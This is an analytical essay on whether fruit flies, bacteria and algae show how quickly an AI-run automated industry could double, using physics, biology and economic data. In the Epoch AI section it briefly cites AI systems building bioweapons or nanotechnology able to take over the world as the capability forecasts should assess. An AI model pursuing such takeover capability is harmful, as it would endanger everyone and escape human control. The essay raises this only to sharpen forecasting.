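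Like Wiblin, he objected that larger and more sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce, and he doubted that a designer could get around this pattern. The proposal partly avoids the problem because only the small flies breed, but the delay may return when they merge into large robots. The proponent allowed a few weeks for merging, based on how long metamorphosis takes in existing animals. That estimate is a guess, since the robots would be about a thousand times heavier than the heaviest insects, and large animals take months or years to grow.

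Davidson's last worry was whether the creatures could be controlled. Factory workers adapt as the economy's needs change, and it is unclear whether DNA could encode so much behaviour or whether the creatures could learn to take instructions. Supporters answered that the creatures need not think, since AI systems could operate them remotely, and one suggested that each fly could grow a microwave antenna. An antenna would get the signal to the fly, but the fly would still need nerves that turn the signal into the right movement, and the designer would have to make those nerves grow the same way every time. Shulman's point about the random wiring of fly brains applies here too.

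Another reader thought the idea came too late to matter, because an AI that understood biology well enough to design such creatures would be so far ahead of people that nobody would need to ask how quickly industry could grow. The proponent disagreed, because good simulators might let AI systems at about human level design them. One of Forethought's authors accepted that industry might skip ordinary robots and go straight to small-scale biotechnology, and agreed to widen the article's third stage to include it.

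The critic who brought up rice straw made the strongest point, that getting the first working robot is the hard part and that producing the rest would be comparatively simple with plenty of biomass. The proponent answered that the flies are there to multiply cells with the right DNA, which would be scarce at the start. Both can be right, since fast breeding would help turn one success into billions but wouldn't help achieve the first.

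### Heat from a dividing bacterium

Physics offers another way to test whether evolution left room for improvement. *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) calculates the least heat an organism must give off when it copies itself. Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had set out the derivation in a 2012 preprint with the same title.

He compared one bacterium becoming two with the reverse process, in which one of the two turns back into the food it came from. By the second law of thermodynamics, the less likely the reverse is, the more disorder the forward process must create, mostly by releasing heat. A bacterium essentially never turns back into food, but England could put a limit on the probability. It must be less likely than all the peptide bonds in the cell, the links that hold its proteins together, breaking by themselves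 within one division time. That led to the inequality

Q / kT ≥ 2n × ln(n × t_b / t_d) − ΔS

Q is the heat released and kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. The cell has n peptide bonds, about 1.6 billion, and each lasts an average of about 600 years (t_b) in water. The division time t_d is 20 minutes. ΔS is the change in entropy, or disorder, inside the system, and England thought this change was small by comparison. The first term on the right comes to about 75n, while growing *E. coli* releases about 220n, less than three times the minimum. MIT News reported that England later raised the ratio to about six, and said the finding suggested that bacteria could grow dramatically faster without breaking the second law.

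England's result sets the minimum heat a cell must give off when dividing at a given speed, but it places almost no limit on the speed itself. The division time appears only inside a logarithm, so halving it raises the minimum heat by less than 2%. A sixfold excess of heat therefore leaves room for far more than a sixfold increase in speed. If a cell went on releasing 220n and the small entropy term were zero, the preprint's formula would allow it to divide in about 5 × 10⁻²⁹ seconds, less time than light takes to cross a proton. Something else must keep bacteria from dividing anywhere near that fast.

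Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, went further and denied that the inequality links growth to decay at all. The general form of the inequality requires each act of copying to produce entropy of at least ln(g/δ), where g is the rate of copying and δ is the rate at which each copy turns back into its exact ingredients. Kolchinsky showed that these cannot both be constant rates per organism. Every chemical reaction can also run backwards, and thermodynamics links the rates of the two directions. If copies often fell apart into their ingredients unaided, the ingredients would also assemble themselves unaided, at least as fast as existing copies could make new ones, and the thing would no longer be a self-replicator in any useful sense.

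Real organisms avoid this problem because they decay into waste, through reactions unrelated to how they grew. About five in 10,000 *E. coli* cells die per generation, and with that death rate the formula gives a minimum of only 7.6 units of entropy. A cell produces more than that by using one molecule of ATP, the fuel that powers most of its chemistry. England estimated the true amount at 3.3 × 10¹¹, more than 40 billion times that minimum. Kolchinsky accepts the underlying physics, which still requires copying to produce some heat. But the second law doesn't imply that bacteria are close to a maximum speed, or provide a useful estimate of how much faster a machine could be.

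### How fast could a cell copy itself?

The chemistry of building proteins gives a tighter limit. A cell needs ribosomes to make new ribosomes, so it cannot double faster than a ribosome can make its own proteins. In *E. coli*, those proteins contain about 7,400 amino acids in total, and a ribosome adds about 21 a second. *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* (2024) calculates that this takes six minutes. The cell takes 20 minutes to double because its ribosomes also have to make all its other proteins.

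Evolution seems to have done well within this limit. In *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth*, Belliveau, Chure and colleagues (2021) made rough estimates for the main processes that might hold *E. coli* back and found little inefficiency in any of them. They identified protein synthesis as the process that governs the growth rate. The fastest known bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles in about ten minutes. Even a cell that made nothing but ribosomes would grow less than twice as fast, assuming the ribosomes of both were the same size and speed as those of *E. coli*. An engineer who wanted a much faster bacterium would have to replace or greatly improve the ribosome, because rearranging the rest of the cell would gain little.

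Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, asked how fast any such chemistry could be. They started from the rate at which molecules drifting in water collide, which for amino acids at the concentration found in a cell is at most about two billion collisions a second. Most collisions form no bond, because only a fraction e^(−E/kT) of them have the minimum energy required, the activation energy E. In the fastest possible replicator in their model, every molecule copies itself, so the doubling time is the number of bonds each has to form divided by the rate of successful collisions. They used 7,400 bonds, as in a ribosome.

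| Activation energy (electronvolts) | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 | 480 seconds |
| 1.0 | 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,000 years |

The 480 seconds in the middle row is close to the ten-minute doubling time of *Vibrio natriegens*, but this doesn't show that bacteria have reached a limit set by physics, because the figure depends on one particular activation energy. Mehta and Kondev estimated from the stiffness of chemical bonds that common reactions need between 0.4 and 1.1 electronvolts. Within that range, the estimated minimum varies from seconds to many thousands of years. They acknowledge that this sensitivity makes it difficult to predict the minimum more exactly.

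A designed replicator could therefore replicate faster than any bacterium if its builders found a catalyst that lowered the activation energy by a tenth of an electronvolt, or if it needed far fewer bonds. With 740 bonds instead of 7,400, the calculated time would fall from 480 seconds to 48. The calculation would not apply to a replicator that worked without water or drifting molecules. This supports the view that designed replicators could in principle be faster than evolved ones, but it does not show that such a catalyst or replicator can exist.

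Making replicators useful, however, could slow them down. Abner, Šverns and colleagues (2023), in *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems*, modelled cells ranging from the simplest replicators to ones as large as *E. coli*. Doubling times rose more with the number of kinds of component than with the total number of components. A replicator that also had to make mining equipment and computer chips would need far more kinds of part than a bacterium does. The models suggest that the fastest replicators will do little except replicate, but because they describe cells, they can't show how much the extra kinds of part would slow a machine.

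Energy supply can matter more than any of this. Mehta and Kondev estimate that bacteria living on scarce nitrite take about 42 days to double, and that some bacteria deep in the ocean crust take between 1 and 100 years, because fuel reaches them so slowly. Both estimates fit what biologists have observed. The energy needed for a given amount of growth varies much less than the speed of growth. Single-celled organisms build about a ten-thousandth of a gram of dry matter for each joule they use, mainly because chemical bonds take a certain amount of energy to make.

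The engineered flies would face that energy requirement even if everything else went well. A billion tonnes of living flies contain perhaps 300 million tonnes of dry matter. Even if they grew as efficiently as microbes, doubling every two days would take about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly humanity's total power use. Less than three weeks later, they would need 5% of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

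## The view that an existence proof says little about industry

The proposal for engineered flies at least gave a target mass, a schedule and a type of fuel, so critics could check it. Many forecasts that mention fruit flies give only the doubling time. In Epoch AI's newsletter in July 2026, JS Denain and Anson Ho objected to forecasts that leave out the engineering, giving their own views rather than the organisation's.

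Denain and Ho were responding to the claim that the world will become unrecognisable within a few years of AI taking over AI research. They quote the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two into that process. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they did all AI research. But the claim also assumes that enough excellent AI workers could build almost anything within a couple of years, and Denain and Ho think hardly anyone has checked this. How long a technology takes to develop depends partly on how hard it is; for example, a nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe.

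Denain and Ho discuss fruit flies in only three sentences of their Epoch AI essay. They accept the flies as an existence proof but doubt that the comparison holds for AI. They don't develop this doubt or their warning about reference classes, but both arguments are easy to reconstruct.

### Which comparison to use

Going from 100,000 humanoid robots, slightly more than companies had built when Forethought counted them, to a billion would be a ten-thousandfold increase, or 13.3 doublings. A forecaster's estimate of how long that would take depends on the doubling time they assume, which in turn depends on what they think robots resemble.

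| Comparison | Doubling time | Time to reach a billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | 2 days | 27 days |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 18 months |
| Solar factories with a one-year energy payback | 8 months | 9 years |
| Electric cars in recent years | 2 years | 27 years |
| Yearly production of all motor vehicles, 2000–2023 | 34 years | 450 years |

The solar row uses the low end of a range cited by one of Forethought's readers, in which panels take one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Because growth compounds, the doubling time is 0.69 of that time. Forethought cites electric cars, smartphones and solar panels as precedents for fast growth, and says all three have doubled about every two years. Solar panels therefore give two different doubling times, one calculated from the energy they generate and the other from the industry's actual growth.

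Doubling times for car production vary even more. Carmakers produced about 58 million vehicles in 2000 and 94 million in 2023, which implies a doubling time 17 times that of electric cars.

Someone who favours one row can always find fault with the others. Car production has grown slowly because demand for cars is limited, so its growth rate is weak evidence of how fast car plants could make more car plants. Fly populations grow quickly only if something else produces their feed. These objections are reasonable, but a forecaster can't decide which matters most without knowing what would limit the growth of an automated industry. A forecaster who knew that could estimate the industry's growth rate directly and would hardly need the comparison.

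### The steps between an organism and an industry

A doubling time also leaves out most of what a forecast of industry needs. Forecasters who start from an organism have to say what the new system would produce, offer a design that could work, and show that the system could make all its own parts and that someone could control it. They also have to estimate how long development would take and how quickly the first working system could grow to industrial scale. The table shows how far three of the forecasts do this.

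| Step | Forethought's fastest robots | *If Anyone Builds It* | Engineered flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Addressed broadly: every machine in a modern economy | Addressed broadly: strong materials and large structures | Addressed: ten billion robots of 100 kilograms |
| Working design | Omitted | Partly addressed, through Drexler and Freitas | Assumed: AI systems design the DNA |
| Making all its own parts | Named as a requirement, then assumed | Assumed | Addressed for the flies' bodies, assumed for the industry they build |
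| Control | Two routes named, neither worked out | Assumed | Assumed: AI systems steer the robots remotely |
| Development time | Omitted | Assumed to be short, because the work is mostly thinking | Addressed by a guess of one to two years |
| Scale-up | Addressed with an experience curve | Addressed with a calculated doubling time of an hour | Addressed, but with the feed assumed |

All three include a product, but a broad product makes the later steps harder. The fly proposal only has to explain how to make one kind of robot, which would then build ordinary factories, while Forethought's replicator must lead to every machine in the economy.

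Making all the parts is the hardest step to skip, because a system that lacks one essential part can grow only as fast as the supply of that part. Binder has a good answer to a similar worry about labour. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. By then, he expects, engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks. A twentyfold increase takes 4.3 doublings, which would give engineers more than four years in an economy that doubles every year, but nine days in one that doubles as fast as a fruit fly population.

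Mines raise the same difficulty. A critic of Forethought cited averages of more than ten years to explore and assess a deposit, 1.8 years to plan and get permits, and 2.6 years to build the mine and start production. One of the authors replied that a mine that takes three years to build doesn't mean the economy must take three years to double. If the economy doubles every year, it can start enough mines today to supply an economy eight times as large in three years. Binder puts mining at about 1% of output, so even eight times the effort would be feasible.

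The reply fails if the economy doubles as fast as a rat population, about every six weeks. Three years would contain 26 doublings, so the economy would have to start enough mines today to supply one 67 million times its size. To avoid this, builders would need to finish mines in weeks. Forethought's author asked how much of the present delay comes from bureaucracy, and how much faster robots could build if they worked day and night on ten times the budget. The answers matter for a forecast of biological doubling times but not for one of yearly doubling.

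Living machines bring an extra problem of control. Another reader of Forethought's article pointed out that an organism designed to make whatever an AI orders has a weakness that viruses or parasites could evolve to exploit. The proponent of engineered flies had answered a general worry about parasites by saying that the design would start from existing animals, such as cattle, which cope with parasites well enough. But farmers and vets look after cattle, and cattle cells aren't designed to make products on outside instruction.

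Scale-up can be slow even if the final doubling time is short. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double every year, but he expects total production to take several years to double after human-level AI arrives, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build more. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. A forecaster who applied the final rate from the start would therefore overestimate total production in the early years. The error would be larger for an industry based on organisms or nanotechnology, because almost none of its equipment exists yet.

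### Epoch's alternative

Denain and Ho propose that forecasters choose a specific technology, state what they assume about the AI, and then estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology or what resources it would need. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of interstellar probes that land in a new star system, build copies of themselves from local materials and launch the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light. Forecasters might assume that each AI can replace a human remote worker and runs on one H100, a powerful AI chip. They would also state how many of these AIs there are, how fast they think and what machinery they can operate.

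Denain and Ho prefer this to GDP forecasts, which they think can miss what matters most. Even if human-level AI raised world output a hundredfold, that figure wouldn't show whether AI systems could build a bioweapon or nanotechnology capable of taking over the world.

The closest existing work is exploratory engineering. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, used a 1980s probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Denain and Ho want similar studies that also vary the AI's abilities, for instance by comparing AI workers at human speed with ones a hundred times faster.

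A simple model shows what they could learn from this. Suppose a design needs n rounds of correction. Each round takes w months of thought at human speed and t months of physical testing, and the AI thinks s times as fast as people. Development then takes

n × (w / s + t)

If each of the 20 rounds in the earlier example takes a year of thought as well as two months of testing, the total is 23 years at human speed, 5.3 years for an AI that thinks ten times as fast, and 3.5 years for one that thinks a hundred times as fast. Even faster thinking could save only about two more months. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that faster thinking doesn't shorten the tests. Anyone who expects such a system within months therefore has to explain why it would need fewer rounds or quicker tests.

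Denain and Ho could think of only one public example of the work they want, Binder's design for a solar power system that might double within weeks. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* specifies the product, the parts and the delays in making them. It estimates how fast a finished system could multiply, but although it allows for "decades of engineering advances", it doesn't estimate how long an AI would take to make them. It also covers only the power supply, and Binder says that robots and chips are harder to analyse and might slow growth more.

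Some critics doubt that even a complete design would show that an industrial explosion is likely. The person who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum liked Binder's work, but thought it showed only that an industrial explosion is possible and revealed "very little about its likelihood". The proponent of engineered flies made a similar concession about that proposal. People could presumably bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean anyone will. Binder does give a reason to expect someone to build an automated economy: any country or US state that refused would watch its neighbours grow rich. That reason applies to technology people know how to build, and is weaker if the design might take decades or never work.

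### What the forecasters can answer

Forethought can fairly say that it used flies and rats only to estimate the maximum speed and never predicted that robots would double every two days. A co-author explained in the comments that this maximum was for very small robots after a long period of experiment, and that it did not depend on an AI designing them by thought alone. A maximum speed can be estimated without saying when it will be reached, so Forethought does not have to account for development time or scale-up. But a limit on how fast industry can double has to come from something capable of industry, so Forethought still needs to base its estimate on a replicator that can make its own parts and follow orders.

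Forecasters who treat organisms as more than a limit also cannot use this reply. At least one introduction to the subject suggests that a machine economy copying itself every few months could be a conservative estimate, because some complex organisms copy themselves in days. That is a claim about what will probably happen, so all six steps are relevant to it.

A second answer is that AI labour would supply whatever is missing. There is good evidence that AI could supply the control ordinary robots need. Binder points out that people have used remotely operated machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures underwater and perform surgery. These machines could do skilled work when a competent person controlled them, so a competent AI should be able to control them too. This argument doesn't extend to fruit flies, because no operator has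 ever controlled one to do factory work.

AI labour could also shorten development, though estimates of how much vary widely. Discussing Forethought's experience curve, a reader suggested that a superintelligence would learn more than people do from each robot it built. One of the authors replied that learning ten times as much would give a one-time jump in progress. If people would need 100 billion robots to reach a doubling time of one month, the superintelligence would need ten billion. On the earlier curve, where cost halves with every three doublings of production, this jump would cut the time to grow a billionfold from 4.3 years to two.

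The reader thought theory might replace experience far more. Modern engineers can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Forethought's author found this persuasive and allowed that a superintelligence might learn 10,000 times as much from each unit. With that figure, the same curve gives about ten weeks. Nobody has measured either ratio, and the bridge is a favourable case because engineers already understand the physics of rope.

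Another reader expected even clumsy nanotechnology to remove the testing problem, since a beaker full of tiny replicators could try a billion experiments at once. Those experiments would speed up everything after the first working replicator, but somebody would still have to design and build that one without them. More AI workers could search faster for a design in which a fast replicator makes all its own parts, but they can't guarantee that such a design exists.

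Some forecasters reply that people shouldn't be expected to come up with a superintelligence's designs, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can be confident about who will win. This is a fair answer to the claim that no design is possible because nobody has produced one, and it may also apply to the means of control. It is much less useful for predicting speed, because the beginner still doesn't know whether the game will last 20 moves or 60.

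In an essay for Epoch AI, Denain and Ho suggest a way around this problem by imagining a billion AIs, each at least as good as the best human experts at nearly every mental task. If forecasters could show that these AIs would build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. If these AIs would probably fail, superintelligence might still succeed, but forecasters who expect it to would know which extra abilities their forecast requires. Yudkowsky and Soares can appeal to such abilities, but Forethought can't, because its article assumes AI labour no better than top humans.

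## Whether an organism's doubling time measures the same thing as a factory's

Comparing a fly's doubling time of two days with a factory's of one year makes sense only if both describe the same kind of growth. A fly population doubles when the number of flies doubles, even if people grow the fruit they eat, whereas an automated economy has to double its mines, smelters and power stations as well as its factories. A 100-tonne factory is also a hundred billion times heavier than a fly, and smaller things tend to copy themselves faster.

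### Food and ore

Fruit fly larvae eat yeast and rotting fruit, which they digest into amino acids and sugars that their bodies can use almost directly, while industry starts with rock. A LessWrong user who commented on *The Industrial Explosion* compared feeding to scavenging finished parts from the ruins of an earlier civilisation instead of smelting ore. The user estimated that organisms spend about one megajoule on each kilogram they add, while industrial machinery takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make.

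The user turned energy into time with a simple division:

t = E / P

E is the energy needed to make a kilogram of equipment, P is the power each kilogram uses, and t is the time the equipment takes to produce its own mass. The user put P for industrial equipment at 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. If E is 100 MJ, t is 116 days at 10 watts and a little over three years at 1 watt. The user's summary of several months to a year fits only the upper part of that power range. An organism that needed 1 MJ per kilogram and used power at the same rate would take between 1.2 and 12 days. On these figures, the difference in the energy needed to build from food and from ore could explain the whole gap between a doubling time of a year for a factory and days for a fly. The calculation assumes that the equipment is almost never idle and that nearly all of it is used to make more equipment.

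Martin (2025), in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, reports that *E. coli* supplied with all its building blocks needs 31.5 millimoles of ATP to build a gram of dry matter, or about 1.1 MJ per kilogram. Ortega-Arzola, Higgins and Cockell (2024), in *The minimum energy required to build a cell*, calculated that joining those building blocks must take at least 0.33 MJ per kilogram.

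The biologists Lynch and Marinov estimate 7.4 MJ. Martin argues that their figure wrongly includes the energy a cell could have gained by burning its ingredients, since a cell can't burn an ingredient and also build with it. Lynch has defended the method. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* (2026) replies that if the method were right, *E. coli* would have to get more than 100 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose, about four times the maximum Martin thinks possible.

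The bigger problem with the 1 MJ estimate is that it counts only ATP, which accounts for part of the energy a cell uses. Mehta and Kondev's figure of a ten-thousandth of a gram per joule equals 10 MJ per kilogram of dry matter. It is presumably higher because it includes food energy that the cell loses as heat. It is the fairer number to compare with industrial figures, which count all the fuel burned. The table's figures for wood, glass, iron and recycled metals come from Low-tech Magazine (2009), and its figure for new aluminium assumes forty barrels of oil per tonne.

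| Product | Energy per kilogram (MJ) |
|---|---|
| Cells fed on ready-made compounds, counting only ATP | 1.1 |
| Cells, counting all the energy they use | about 10 |
| Wood | 3–7 |
| Recycled steel | 6–15 |
| Recycled aluminium | 11–17 |
| Glass | 18–35 |
| Iron from ore | 20–25 |
| Industrial machinery, on average | about 100 |
| Aluminium from ore | about 260 |

Making iron from ore takes only two or three times as much energy as making dry cell mass. The gap becomes hundredfold when the comparison counts only ATP for organisms but finished machinery for factories. If organisms need 10 MJ, the same division gives them doubling times of 12 to 116 days, so food explains a tenfold difference in speed and something else must explain the rest of the flies' advantage.

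Industry can also scavenge materials. Recycling aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make it new, so an automated economy could grow faster at first by melting down old cars and aircraft. Machines that consumed living matter would have the same advantage until the supply ran out. The Earth holds roughly a trillion tonnes of biomass, and a billion tonnes of such machines, doubling every two days, would use it up within 20 days.

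### Organisms that start from air

Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that plants, algae and cyanobacteria don't need ready-made food, and gave duckweed as an example. The first user replied that duckweed usually doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days, which is still fast. Some microbes are faster. The cyanobacterium in *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* (2015) doubled in 1.9 hours on light, carbon dioxide and dissolved nutrients, and *Toward Sustainability* (2026), a review of such organisms, still cites that figure. The marine alga in *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth* doubles in about two hours.

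These microbes grow fast even though their growth takes a lot of energy. By Martin's figures, building a cell from carbon dioxide takes almost five times as much ATP as building it from ready-made compounds, and the cell has to make that ATP from light. Barten, Chin-On and colleagues found in *Growth parameter estimation and model simulation for three industrially relevant microalgae* that the most efficient of their algae gained 1.78 grams of dry matter per mole of photons. A mole of visible photons carries about 0.22 MJ, so a kilogram of dry algae takes about 120 MJ of light, which is more than the user's estimate for a kilogram of machinery.

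Algae absorb an exceptional amount of power for their weight. To double in two hours at 120 MJ per kilogram, each kilogram of dry cells has to absorb about 12 kilowatts, more than a thousand times what the user assumed for industrial equipment. Cells can do this because they are only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which gives them a very large surface for their weight to absorb light. Algae are therefore a counterexample to any claim that a replicator starting from raw materials must take months to double.

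But algae use raw materials that are easy to collect. Carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts reach the cell already separated, whereas a mining company has to crush and melt large amounts of rock to extract a little metal. Diatoms, a group of algae, build shells of silica, the main ingredient of glass, but the silica they use is already dissolved in water. Algae do not smelt metal or make motors, copper wire or computer chips, and the heat of a furnace would destroy their proteins and DNA.

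The algae that doubled in 1.9 hours relied on equipment they didn't make. People supplied constant lamplight, a vessel at 41°C and gas containing 3% carbon dioxide, about 70 times the share in ordinary air. The 1.9 hours includes only the growth of the cells, while a factory's doubling time also has to include making more of the equipment it relies on.

### The trend across sizes

Suppose engineers found a way for machines to gather their materials as easily as algae do. They would still have to choose how big to make the machines. Freitas and Merkle fitted a line through their 126 species and nine artificial systems:

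t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

Here t is the replication time in seconds and M is the replicator's mass in kilograms. *E. coli*, which weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, is a good check on the units. The formula gives it a replication time of 53 minutes, which is reasonable for a bacterium. With the mass in grams, it would give five hours.

| Replicator | Mass | Time on the trend | Time in nature or in the design |
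|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 53 minutes | 20 minutes in rich food |
| Fruit fly | 1 mg | 6.5 days | 7–11 days from egg to first eggs |
| Rat | 0.3 kg | 5 months | 3 weeks of pregnancy |
| "Auxon", a machine proposed by Lackner and Wendt | 20 kg | 14 months | 4.6 months |
| NASA's proposed lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's proposed space probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

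A forecaster who uses the fruit fly's doubling time is choosing the doubling time of something that weighs one milligram. On the same trend, a 100-tonne system takes ten years to replicate, 560 times as long as the fly. A system that replicates in a week would weigh 1.3 milligrams, and one that replicates in a year would weigh ten kilograms. Anyone who uses the fly as evidence about factories needs a reason to ignore the rest of the trend, which predicts that factories replicate slowly.

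Freitas and Merkle drew that conclusion themselves. They expected machines a metre or more across to take months or years to copy themselves unless they used nanotechnology. Growing a millionfold takes about twenty rounds of copying, or 2 to 20 years at that pace, and they thought few investors would wait so long for a factory that might be obsolete by the end. Devices that copied themselves in 1,000 seconds could do it in 20,000 seconds, or 5.6 hours. (The book has 200,000 seconds, which is ten times too long.)

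The trend is not a reliable forecast for slow factories either. The lunar factory would replicate ten times faster than the trend predicts, and the probe almost four times slower. Freitas worked on both designs, so their replication times show only what he and his colleagues thought feasible. It is also unclear what counts as one replicator. If the roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes of objects that people have made counted as one, the trend would predict more than 3,000 years for it to replicate. But a world economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in 23 years, because people add to it one factory at a time.

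Larger data sets suggest that size slows organisms less than this. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022) compares the maximum rate at which individuals of 934 kinds of organism gain weight. This rate falls roughly as the fifth root of mass in animals and in complex single-celled organisms that eat others. It falls much more slowly with size in organisms that live on light, and rises with size in bacteria that need food. *Cell size, genome size, and maximum growth rate are near‐independent dimensions* (Westoby, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) finds almost no link between size and maximum growth rate across bacteria and archaea, another group of microbes. If replication time rose with the fifth root of mass instead of the fourth, extrapolating from the fly to 100 tonnes would give a replication time of 2.8 years instead of ten.

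Lynch and colleagues also suggest that slightly harmful mutations slow the growth of large organisms. These organisms usually have small populations, in which chance can outweigh natural selection when a mutation does little harm, so such mutations build up over time. If that is right, engineers designing a large replicator could avoid this part of the slowdown.

### Copying time and doubling time

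Replication time and doubling time are equal only when each replicator has become two by the end of one generation. If a generation lasts g and the population grows R-fold in that time, the doubling time is

T = g × ln 2 / ln R

If each generation is a hundred times larger than the last (R = 100), the doubling time T is the generation time g divided by 6.6. A fly population with the 6.5-day generation time that the trend gives would then double about every day. Large organisms can also double in much less than a generation. If trees took ten years to flower and then each left a thousand growing seedlings, their population would double about once a year.

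Freitas and Merkle's data mix several measures of replication time. For bacteria they used the time between cell divisions, for trees the time to first flowering, and for mammals the length of pregnancy, which leaves out the years a young animal may need to grow up. Only the bacterial figures are doubling times. A rat's pregnancy lasts three weeks, while a rat population takes about six weeks to double. For humans, the corresponding figures are nine months and 18 years.

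It is unclear which of these a factory resembles. A fly can have hundreds of young because each egg is tiny and the larva finds its own food. A factory could do the same if it sent out small "seeds" that gathered materials and grew. If it had to build a hundred full-sized copies, it would have to process a hundred times its own mass, so a large brood would save no time.

Nor does giving a replicator more equipment always make it faster. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall treats this in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*. If a machine takes s assembly steps to build and has n arms that each perform a steps a second, it copies itself in

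g = s / (n × a)

Adding a second arm to a self-copying machine doubles its working speed, but if it also makes the machine twice as complex, there are twice as many steps to complete and copying takes as long as before.

### Many small units

If small replicators are quicker, engineers could build an industry from a great many of them. The engineered flies that would merge into robots are one version of this idea, and Forethought's atomic-scale machines are another. Besides the example of living things, there is some reason to expect small machines to be quicker. Freitas and Merkle describe Freitas's 1996 conjecture that a replicator works best on parts about the same size as its own. A robot made of centimetre-sized parts would waste time if it had to start from millimetre-sized ones. A machine that builds from atoms should therefore have atom-sized tools, which also have shorter distances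 to move.

The LessWrong user who compared food with ore thought this advantage would disappear once the units piled up. A single cell in water can lose heat and take in material on every side. In a pile, the units block one another, and heat can leave only through the pile's outer surface, as it would from one large body.

Fast-growing machinery is harder to cool when it is packed together. A kilogram of machinery that doubles every two days and takes 100 MJ per kilogram to build uses about 400 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat. If a tonne of it is spread in a thin layer over 1,000 square metres, each square metre gives off 400 watts, less than half of what strong sunlight delivers. If the same tonne forms a cube one metre across with five sides exposed, each exposed square metre has to shed 80,000 watts. Without a coolant, the surface would need to reach about 800°C to radiate that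 heat away. These figures don't depend on the size of the individual units.

Making the cube twice as wide gives it eight times the mass but only four times the surface, so its doubling time has to be twice as long to keep it from getting hotter. Doubling time then rises with the cube root of mass, which is even steeper than Freitas and Merkle's trend.

Living cells show a similar effect. According to *Body-Mass Scaling of Metabolic Rate*, cells inside large mammals use energy more slowly than cells inside small ones. The difference is smaller in freshly removed liver cells and not significant in muscle and skin cells grown in culture, so most of the slowdown seems to come from being part of a large body. Ahluwalia (2017), in *Allometric scaling in-vitro*, modelled balls of cells without blood vessels and found that they followed the same pattern as whole animals when oxygen ran short in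 part of the ball. Being packed together probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because growth rates fall less steeply with size than models based on limited supply predict.

Algae slow down in the same way, because cells near the surface of a culture shade those below. The alga that doubles in two hours yields a little over 40 grams per square metre a day in a laboratory culture under simulated outdoor light. At that yield, the culture can double every two hours only while it holds less than about five grams per square metre. A culture holding 100 grams per square metre would take two and a half days to double.

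Small machines also have to combine their products if the economy needs anything large. In a common design for a molecular factory, tiny machines make parts and successively larger ones join them until the object is finished. Hall's analysis, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, shows that if every stage is a scale model of the one before, a factory with a thousand times the mass takes ten times as long to produce its own mass. A layout with channels that branch like blood vessels would reduce that to 5.6 times, but Hall cautioned that nobody knew whether engineers could build the machinery that way.

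Engineers can get around the packing problem by pumping a coolant through the pile, as they do in car engines, or by spreading the machines out. The LessWrong user pointed out that large machines can be spread out too, as solar farms already are, so good cooling is no reason to prefer tiny units. Small self-copying units also have to carry their copying equipment with them. An excavator can use most of its weight for digging because other machines do the refining and manufacturing.

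Industry has plenty of room to spread out. Everything people have made weighs 1.1 trillion tonnes and would cover the Earth in a layer only about a millimetre deep, not the centimetre the user estimated. Total heat is a tighter limit. If that mass doubled every two days at 100 MJ per kilogram, it would give off about 4 × 10¹⁷ watts, twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it doubled once a year, it would give off about 1% as much heat as the Earth receives in sunlight. The commenter on Forethought's article who proposed engineered flies suggested that fusion power could help industry keep growing quickly, but fusion would add to the heat.

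## What production and energy data give without any biology

Organisms and factories differ in materials, size and surroundings, so breeding rates can't settle how fast industry could grow. In his series on the industrial explosion, Damon Binder instead uses US government accounts to calculate how quickly present mines, factories and power stations could copy themselves. He then uses physics and engineering to estimate how much faster a new kind of power supply could copy itself. Neither calculation uses data on organisms, so both can test the claim that doubling times could fall to weeks.

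### From national accounts to a growth rate

The input-output tables that Binder uses record what each industry buys from the others. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses for them every five years, and the newest cover 2017. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

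These tables can be used to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. For example, suppose an economy has only two industries, one making machines and the other making electricity, and robots, which count as machines, do all the work. The machine industry needs $1 of installed machines and uses up $0.20 of electricity to make $1 of machines a year. The electricity industry needs $3 of installed machines to make $1 of electricity a year.

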